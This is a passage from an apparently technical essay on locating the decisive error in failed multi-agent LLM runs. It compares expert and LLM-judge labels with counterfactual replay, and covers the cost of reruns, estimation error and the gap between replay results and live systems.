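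These scores measure agreement with experts who read the logs and reached a consensus. A decisive error is defined causally, but nobody corrected the labelled steps and reran the teams to confirm the labels. Several of the methods include a "counterfactual" check, in which a model predicts what would have happened if the step had been corrected. This check can improve agreement with the experts, but it doesn't test whether the method or the experts are right.

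Replay suggests that labels of this kind are unreliable. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted programming agents from successive points in failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each. A sharp fall in that chance marks the step that caused the failure. They also asked four leading models to act as judges and label the first mistake. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases, and the newest judges reported mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs.

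Judges may also disagree about what counts as decisive. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines runs that failed because an agent left something out. The official answer for these runs is the point at which the agent gave up, but models tended to choose an earlier root cause. Explaining the official definition to one judge raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set of runs, though always naming the last step, without reading the run, scored 88% on the same set.

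Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, inserts a known error into a successful run, so it doesn't rely on experts. Deng and colleagues' method identifies the right step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from the benchmark. But inserted errors can leave traces, so a high score could reflect how the benchmark was built. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that for one type of agent, choosing the last step that contains any reasoning locates the error 99.7% of the time.

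Even a correctly identified decisive step doesn't fully measure influence, because it is only one place where a correction would have helped, and there may be several. Lyu and colleagues corrected flawed intermediate outputs in 83 failed software runs and reran them, and 78 then succeeded. This is good evidence that those outputs were worth fixing, although some runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without the corrections.

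### The cost of replay

The number of reruns is the number of messages times the replacements per message times the repetitions of each replacement. A log with 200 messages, two replacements per message and 100 repetitions requires 40,000 reruns, plus the same-input controls. Shapley values for 20 steps, with 50 random orders and 20 repetitions, require about 20,000. Each rerun only has to cover what happens after the change, so testing a late message takes less compute than testing an early one.

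Chen and colleagues show how far a small budget goes. If n alternatives share R reruns equally and the outcome has variance σ² for each, the random error in one alternative's estimated advantage over the others has variance

σ²n² / (R(n − 1))

For a yes-or-no outcome, 16 reruns split among four alternatives leave a standard error of up to 29 percentage points. This error doesn't depend directly on the number of agents, but a longer run has more decisions to test, so a fixed budget leaves fewer reruns for each. Replay still did much better than prediction in a team of two agents. With four reruns per alternative, its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with those from a separate set of 16, compared with 0.29 for a neural network trained on the same reruns to predict the outcomes.

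Prediction can still help decide what to replay. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a model on replay results to predict which events in a log have large effects. On types of log that were not in its training data, the model's top five choices included 93% of the events that replay ranked highest. On types that were, they included 95%, compared with 74% for network centrality. However, the training replays removed events, so the model predicts the effects of deletion and has the same bias as that method.

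Choosing the messages with the largest estimated effects in a quick first pass creates another bias, because some of those estimates are large partly by chance. A fresh set of reruns for the chosen messages gives a fairer estimate.

### From replay to live systems

A replay shows how the agents in a recorded situation respond to a change that none of them expects. As in the deterrence game, they may respond differently once they learn that A has changed permanently. A replay also predicts poorly if the recorded situations are unusual. For example, an archive of failures may contain mainly the occasions when B trusted A too much.

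The estimated influence also depends on how far the experimenter lets the run continue. Lorè and colleagues distinguish a message's effect on the next action, with the history fixed, from the effect of a change when the agents play the rest of the game again. In a repeated game, each action becomes part of the partner's next prompt, so a small shift in one round can grow or disappear in later rounds. Splicing old logs together doesn't capture these later effects. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that stitched logs give wrong scores when a run switches from one model to another, because the run would have gone differently with the new model.

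Replays usually rely on simulated tools because actions such as sending an email or completing a trade can't be undone. *Causal Agent Replay* excludes real tools with side effects for this reason. If B behaves more cautiously with real money than in a simulation, its measured response to A will be wrong, and repeating the simulation won't reveal the error.

A model that explains recorded failures well won't necessarily succeed in a live run either. Canale and Soulis also asked models to supervise runs step by step and replace at most one action, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest of the five live supervisors.

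The surest way to check whether a replayed effect holds in the live system is to run a small randomised trial there, using a change that can do no harm. If replay predicts that A's warnings raise B's sales by 15 points, an operator could withhold a random selection of the warnings and compare B's sales with and without them. With 400 warnings sent and 400 withheld, and sales rates like those in the example, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the trial could distinguish an effect of 15 points from no effect, but not from an effect of 10.
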